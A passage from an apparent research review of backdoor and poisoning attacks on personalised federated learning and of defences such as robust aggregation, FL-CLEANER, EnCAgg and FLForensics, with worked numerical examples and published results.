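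**Meta-learning** has the most direct evidence. Per-FedAvg and pFedMe share the whole model, and Lyu and colleagues' attacks on them are consistent with the finding that adapting a fully shared model offers little protection. Clients could apply Simple-Tuning to a meta-learned model, but resetting the final layer would discard one trained to adapt quickly. Chen and colleagues' defence for federated meta-learning also replaced that layer, but most of its benefit seemed to come from adding random parameters throughout the model, so resetting one layer may not be enough.

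Of the methods tested, FedEM is the closest to clustering. Its clients share every component and keep only their mixing weights private, and it gave no protection in the experiments by Qin and colleagues. In CFL, FL+HC, IFCA and PACFL, clients in the same cluster also share the whole model, so a backdoor that enters a cluster should spread within it much as it does under FedAvg.

Giving each client in a cluster a private classifier would help less than the FedRep results suggest. Clustering groups clients with similar data, and both BapFL and Neurotoxin worked better when clients' data were similar. No one in this dispute tested the combination, so an operator shouldn't assume that using both protections gives the full benefit of each.

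None of these studies attacked distillation. In FedMD and KT-pFL, clients exchange predictions and keep all their parameters private, so BapFL would have no shared layers to poison. A malicious client could still influence what other models learn about the public examples. *BDPFL* proposes distillation as part of a defence for personalised models.

The risk is higher when the server sends every participant a common model, as in FedDistill and FedDF. Each participant can then use its copy to look for triggers like those of Bad-PFL. In FedDF, the server also initialises the common model by averaging the clients' parameters, so each client's parameters affect it.

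## Telling malicious clients from unusual ones

Private layers limit what a malicious client can reach, but the server still has to combine what clients share. It can remove contributions that look wrong, but in all three designs these may come from honest clients with unusual data. In distillation, such a client may be the only one that recognises trucks. In clustering, it may be a household that the server put in the wrong group. In meta-learning, it may be a client whose data pull the starting point in a different direction from everyone else's.

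### A rare client and an inconspicuous attacker

Suppose five honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0. The last comes from a rare client, such as the only children's hospital in a group of hospitals. A malicious client sends 1.4. The server removes the value farthest from the median, which is 1.05, and averages the rest. It therefore removes 3.0 and gets

$$\frac{0.9+1.0+1.0+1.1+1.4}{5}=1.08$$

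The mean of the five honest updates is 1.4. The server has dropped an honest client and kept the attacker, and its result is off from the honest mean by 0.32. A plain average of all six values would have been exactly 1.4, so the filter caused the entire error in this parameter. The attacker's update could still plant a backdoor through other parameters. The median (1.05) and the trimmed mean (1.125, with one value dropped from each end) also give the rare client little influence.

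A looser filter would keep the rare client, but it would also let an attacker send 3.0. If the filter stays strict, it removes the same hospital in every round, so the shared model never learns from that hospital's patients. ExpGuard's shrinking weights would have the same effect more gradually.

### An error that no rule can remove

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that this problem has no complete solution. In a simplified example, four clients send 1 and a fifth sends 3. If the fifth is honest, the correct average is 1.4. If it is malicious, the correct average is 1. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so whatever it returns will be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of them.

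More generally, let a share $\alpha$ of the clients send $b$ and the rest send 0. If everyone is honest, the mean is $\alpha b$ and the variance among honest clients is $\zeta^2=\alpha(1-\alpha)b^2$. If the clients sending $b$ are malicious, the correct mean is 0. Any answer misses by at least $\alpha b/2$ in one of the two cases, which makes the squared error at least

$$\left(\frac{\alpha b}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\alpha\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\alpha)}\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha\,\zeta^2}{4}$$

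The theorem extends this to training. For any algorithm, there are clients for which the squared length of the final model's gradient on the honest data is at least of order $\alpha\zeta^2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of malicious clients and $\zeta^2$ limits how far honest clients' gradients lie from their average. This minimum error grows with the malicious share and with the differences among honest clients, however much data each client has.

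The result depends on several conditions:

- The server wants one model that minimises the average loss of all honest clients.
- It has no information about who is honest apart from what clients send. Trusted data might help it tell the two cases apart.
- The theorem describes a worst case, so a particular group of clients may be easier to protect.
- Honest clients still disagree at the best common model. If one large model can fit everyone's data, their gradients all shrink towards zero, and training can reach the optimum if the malicious share is small enough.

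Karimireddy and colleagues also propose a remedy for rules that do much worse than the bound, such as Krum and the median. The server randomly splits the updates into groups of $s$, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. This cuts the variance among honest averages by a factor of about $s$, but the malicious share can rise by the same factor because one attacker corrupts its whole group's average. The product $\alpha\zeta^2$ therefore stays roughly the same, as the bound requires.

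Clustering could change the result because it drops the first condition. If the client that sends 3 gets its own model, the server no longer has to decide whether that client is malicious. The other four clients get a model at 1, which is correct either way.

Clustering also helps with the attacker in the first example. Once clustering has separated out the rare client, the remaining updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The attacker's update, 1.4, is now the farthest from the median, and removing it gives the correct mean of 1.0. The variance among honest clients has fallen from 0.644 to 0.005, while the malicious share of clients has risen only from a sixth to a fifth.

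The rare client gains less because, alone in its cluster, it learns from no other client, and if the attacker joins it, half of the cluster is malicious. All of this also assumes that the server formed the clusters correctly, but attackers can manipulate the assignment.

### What the server never sees

A server that inspects every contribution still doesn't see the models clients use, because clients adapt them locally or keep some parameters private. The server can test a shared starting point, but the result is a poor guide to accuracy after adaptation. Clients could report how well their own models work, but malicious clients can lie, and honest ones can't test for a trigger they have never seen.

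Even if every client reports honestly, an average can hide harm to a small group. A backdoor with an average success rate of 5 percent across 1,000 clients may work 5 percent of the time for everyone, or every time for one cluster of 50. A two-point fall in average accuracy could mean that 50 clients lost 40 points each, but an operator might dismiss it as ordinary variation between rounds.

Khan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for each class as well as for each client. In real datasets some classes are much rarer than others, so a model can fail on a rare class with little effect on its overall accuracy.

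### Clients that resemble the attackers

In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) measured which clients a backdoor reaches. In their attack, CollaPois, malicious clients coordinate their updates to keep pulling the shared model in the same direction. Honest clients have different data, so their updates point in many directions and partly cancel, which leaves less to oppose the attackers.

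The researchers ranked honest clients on FEMNIST by a score that adds accuracy on clean images to attack success. They then compared each group's mix of labels with that of the attackers' data, using a cosine similarity with a maximum of 1:

| Honest clients | Similarity to attackers' data | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98.5 |
| Next 24% | 0.91 | 67.1 |
| Next 25% | 0.90 | 58.2 |
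| Bottom half | 0.85 | 31.6 |

Attack success averages about 47 percent when weighted by group size, but this average represents neither the top 1 percent nor the bottom half. Success was bound to fall from the first row to the last because the ranking includes it, but similarity also falls, which is more informative. Lai and colleagues explain that clients with data like the attackers' produce updates that point in similar directions, so the poisoned model suits them better.

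Part of the pattern may come from how the paper measures attack success. It counts every triggered image that receives the target label, including images for which that label is correct. A client whose images mostly belong to the target class would therefore get a high score even from an unpoisoned model. Subtracting each client's score on an unpoisoned model would remove this effect.

When only 0.5 percent of clients were malicious, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time for 15 percent of honest clients, even with robust training. In a dataset of tweets with 5,600 clients, that is 28 malicious clients.

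Client-level results also reveal weaknesses in defences that averages can hide. When clipping or noise was used on FEMNIST to defend MetaFed, a personalised method based on distillation, the backdoor still affected more than 60 percent of honest clients, even though accuracy stayed high and average attack success fell. Krum reduced the attack's success but lowered accuracy by 25 points on average.

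More uneven data raised CollaPois's average success only slightly, from 79.9 percent at a Dirichlet parameter of 100 to 83.3 percent at 0.01. BapFL became much less effective when clients' data differed, probably because it has to work through private classifiers. CollaPois also did slightly worse on more uneven data when used against MetaFed. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because clients have fewer similar neighbours to learn from, which slows the spread of the backdoor.

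They did not test a clustering or meta-learning method. Clustering might make the pattern in the table worse, because attackers would train with the clients most like them.

### Filters that use outside information

The lower bound assumes that the server has only the clients' reports to go on. Some recent filters give it something more.

Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025), in *FL-CLEANER*, give the server a small set of trusted images, 250 for untargeted attacks and 500 for backdoors. **FL-CLEANER** works as follows:

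1. Before federated training, the server trains its own copy of the model on the trusted images. It records the model's activations, the values that the layers compute for each image.
2. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on these activations. The autoencoder should reconstruct normal activations well and abnormal ones badly.
3. In each round, the server runs every client's model on the trusted images and measures the autoencoder's reconstruction error.
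4. It sorts the clients by error, accepts the one with the lowest and keeps accepting the next until it reaches a gap larger than 30 percent of the range between the lowest and highest errors. It removes everyone beyond that gap.

Suppose four honest clients have errors of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9, the last from a rare client, and a malicious client has an error of 6.0. The range is 5, so the server allows gaps of up to 1.5. It keeps all four honest clients and removes the malicious one. Without the malicious client, the range is 0.9 and the server allows gaps of up to 0.27. The rare client's error is 0.5 above the next highest, so the server removes it.

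The published false-removal rates are consistent with this. Under untargeted attacks, FL-CLEANER removed every malicious client and no honest ones. Without an attack, it removed less than 1 percent of honest clients. In a system of 100 clients, even that low rate could mean that the same client is excluded almost every time. Ben Ghali and colleagues don't report how the removals were distributed among clients.

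The tests used 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and two ways of dividing the data unevenly. For backdoors, the researchers report attack success and accuracy but no false-removal rate. On Fashion-MNIST, the Neurotoxin attack succeeded 100 percent of the time without a defence, 43.9 percent with a filter called FLDetector and 0.3 percent with FL-CLEANER. Accuracy was 59.6 percent without a defence, 71.4 percent with FLDetector and 69.1 percent with FL-CLEANER. Two of the four backdoor tests are less informative because the attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time even without a defence.

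*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces trusted data with trusted clients. At least two clients must be known with certainty to be honest, and the method allows for up to half of the honest clients to be known. The server reduces each update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which updates vary most. It uses the distances between the known honest clients' updates to set how close two updates must be to count as neighbours, then looks for a dense group of updates near those of the known honest clients.

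Honest clients with unusual data may fall outside this group. A small generator places artificial points around the group's edge to bridge the gap to nearby outliers. The server then repeats the clustering and discards the artificial points before averaging the real updates.

The choice of reference clients strongly affects which clients the server accepts, as a one-dimensional version of the rare-client example shows. If the two clients known to be honest sent 0.9 and 1.0, neighbours must be within 0.1 of each other, so the server excludes both the attacker at 1.4 and the rare client at 3.0. If they sent 1.0 and 3.0, the permitted distance is 2, and the server accepts all six clients. To protect a rare client without admitting attackers, the server would need several clients known to be honest, including some with similarly unusual data.

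EnCAgg's main advantage is that it doesn't need an honest majority. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, it reached 81.6 percent accuracy without an attack. Under an attack that makes small changes to honest-looking updates, its accuracy was 81.0 percent when 10 percent of the clients were malicious and 80.7 percent when 60 percent were. FLTrust's accuracy in the same two cases was 56.5 and 20.2 percent. FLGuardian, a clustering filter, almost matched EnCAgg in the first case, with 80.4 percent accuracy, but fell to 16.6 percent in the second.

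Those figures don't establish how EnCAgg treats unusual clients. Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-removal rate or describe dividing the images unevenly among clients. When they removed the generator in a news-recommendation test, performance fell by only about 0.1 points. Either the generator kept few honest updates from being removed, or the average score didn't reflect what those clients gained.

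The comparison also omits a simple alternative, training only on clients known to be honest. When 60 percent of the 20 clients are malicious, eight are honest, and the server may know up to four of them. No attacker could disrupt training on those four alone.

### Tracing attackers after deployment

If filtering during training fails, an operator can still look for the malicious clients once someone notices a suspicious error. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes FLForensics for this purpose. By default, the server stores the shared model and each participating client's update every ten rounds of training. After deployment, the method needs one input $x$ that the attack caused the model to misclassify as $y$.

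The server estimates how much each client contributed to the error. If $\ell(x,y;w)$ is the loss for giving $x$ the wrong label $y$, a small update $\Delta$ changes that loss by about $\nabla\ell\cdot\Delta$. Client $i$'s influence score adds up the reductions over the stored rounds in which it took part:

$$s_i=-\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot\Delta_i^t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the server's learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, a gradient of (2, 0) and an update of (−1, 3) add 2 to the score, because the update made the wrong answer more likely.

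Honest clients can also have high scores. If the attack makes the model label a marked car as a bird, an honest client with many pictures of birds also makes the answer "bird" more likely. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s_i'$, for a random image labelled "bird". The honest client should score highly on both images, while an attacker should score highly mainly on the triggered one.

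The server clusters clients by their two scores, $s$ and $s'$, and treats clusters with a positive average $s$ as suspicious. It flags a suspicious cluster as malicious if its ratio of $s'$ to $s$ is no higher than the ratio for all suspicious clusters combined. Suppose 20 attackers each have $s = 4$ and $s' = 1$, while 10 honest clients with many birds each have $s = 3$ and $s' = 3$. The combined ratio is 50/110, or about 0.45. The server flags the attackers, whose ratio is 0.25, but not the honest clients, whose ratio is 1.

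The next table shows how much the second score helps. It also includes FLDetector, which uses earlier rounds to predict each client's updates and flags clients during training if their updates deviate from the predictions. The attack is a backdoor, and 20 percent of clients are malicious. Each cell gives the percentage of honest clients accused, then the percentage of malicious clients missed.

| Data | FLDetector | First score only | FLForensics |
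|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.8 / 85.0 | 12.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13.8 / 10.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MNIST | 3.8 / 5.0 | 12.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 97.5 / 100 | 12.5 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 43.8 / 87.5 | 12.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Across all three attacks in the main tests, FLForensics wrongly flagged at most 3.8 percent of honest clients and missed at most 12.5 percent of malicious ones. With the most uneven data tested, it missed 15 percent of malicious clients but flagged no honest ones.

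Even a low rate of false accusations is a problem when attackers are rare. In a system of 100,000 clients with 100 attackers, accusing 3.8 percent of honest clients would mean about 3,800 false accusations. Jia and colleagues tested no malicious share below 10 percent, arguing that smaller attacks don't work well, but CollaPois suggests that some do.

The method also depends on starting from an error caused by an attack. The threshold is an average of the suspects' ratios, so at least one suspect cluster always falls at or below it, even if the error was an ordinary mistake. When the trigger was too small to work, FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and accused ten honest ones. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the two scores differ enough to indicate an attack.

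Once the server has identified attackers, it can retrain without them. In the CIFAR-10 test where tracing missed 10 percent of the attackers, retraining reduced attack success from 17.4 to 5.6 percent and slightly improved accuracy. FedRecover is meant to save work by using stored updates to estimate what honest clients would have sent. Khan and colleagues found that it reached about 76 percent accuracy in one test, while retraining from scratch with the same amount of communication reached about 80 percent.

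Storage also limits tracing. The small CIFAR-10 network required 15 gigabytes for 100 clients and 150 stored rounds. With the 11-million-parameter network from the earlier traffic calculation, the updates alone would take 44 megabytes × 100 × 150, or 660 gigabytes. With millions of phones, most clients would appear in few or none of the stored rounds.

Personalisation raises further difficulties that these experiments don't cover. A client that notices an error would have to share the input, which may be a private photograph. The error may also occur only in the client's adapted model, which the server doesn't have. After an attack on cluster assignment, the updates that harm a model may all come from honest clients in the wrong cluster. Influence scores would then probably point to those clients instead of the one that caused the wrong assignment.

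### The conflict with secure aggregation

All three methods require the server to examine individual clients' models or updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. In a common form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients with updates of 0.9 and 1.0 agree on 5, they send 5.9 and −4.0. The server learns little from either value, but their sum is still 1.9.

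With secure aggregation, the server in the rare-client example would learn only that six updates add up to 8.4. It could compute the plain average but couldn't compare the 3.0 with the 1.4. FLForensics makes the conflict worse, because the server has to keep individual updates long after training, and anyone who later gets access to them may be able to extract private information.

As a compromise, the server could use secure aggregation within random groups of clients and apply a robust rule to the group averages, as in the remedy by Karimireddy and colleagues. Larger groups hide individuals better but are more likely to contain an attacker. If 5 percent of clients are malicious, a random group of five contains at least one about 23 percent of the time, while a group of 20 does about 64 percent of the time, so most of the averages would be contaminated at that size.

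Clustering weakens the privacy protection. If an IFCA cluster has only one active member in a round, the sum that the server receives for it is that client's update. Rare clients are the most likely to be alone in a cluster, so they risk both removal as outliers and exposure through small sums. Requiring a minimum number of participants per sum would protect their privacy but would delay or prevent their training.

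Defences that run on the client avoid the conflict. Cryptographic methods such as EBS-CFL and SVAFD reduce it, but their checks have to be fixed in advance. An operator who later suspects an attack can't go back and examine what a particular client sent.

### Easy data and small attacks

Published detection rates also depend on how hard the test was. Khan and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used only MNIST, where attacks do little harm. With 20 percent of clients malicious and a trimmed mean on the server, a strong untargeted attack lowered FedAvg's accuracy by less than one point on MNIST but by as much as 50 percent on CIFAR-10. When Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, it made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST but missed every malicious client on FEMNIST. FL-CLEANER's near-perfect results come only from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so they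 may not carry over to harder data.

How researchers simulate differences between clients also matters. One popular method divides clients into one group per class and gives each group extra examples of that class, so clients within a group have nearly the same mix of data. A Dirichlet split, which Khan and colleagues consider closer to real data, forms no such groups and gives clients different numbers of examples.

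They compared the two splits on Fashion-MNIST, using the most uneven setting of each. Under the same attack, accuracy with a trimmed mean fell from 84 to 75 percent with the grouped split and from 86 to 59 percent with the Dirichlet split. FLForensics appears to have used the grouped split for its image datasets. If so, every unusual client in those experiments had several others like it, unlike the lone children's hospital.

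Training speed can also distort results. About 40 percent of the surveyed papers had clients send a single gradient per round instead of using FedAvg. Training then takes many more rounds, which gives attackers more time to do damage. A defence may therefore seem to prevent harm that faster training would have avoided. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, likewise criticises inconsistent test conditions and unrealistic threat models.

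Researchers also disagree about how much harm a few attackers can do. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), by Shejwalkar and others, argued that production systems are fairly robust because attackers can realistically control only a tiny share of clients. The later test on Stack Overflow supports this for untargeted attacks. Lai and colleagues object that such conclusions rest on average accuracy, which can stay high while an attack succeeds against a minority of clients.

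Both claims could be true, since the Stack Overflow test measured overall accuracy under an untargeted attack, while CollaPois measured a backdoor's effect on each client. CollaPois has not been shown to work at the scale of the Stack Overflow test, which had about 60 times as many clients as the largest dataset in CollaPois. A fair test would run the backdoor at that scale with a realistic number of attackers and report how many honest clients it affected, excluding those that a clean model would also have misled.
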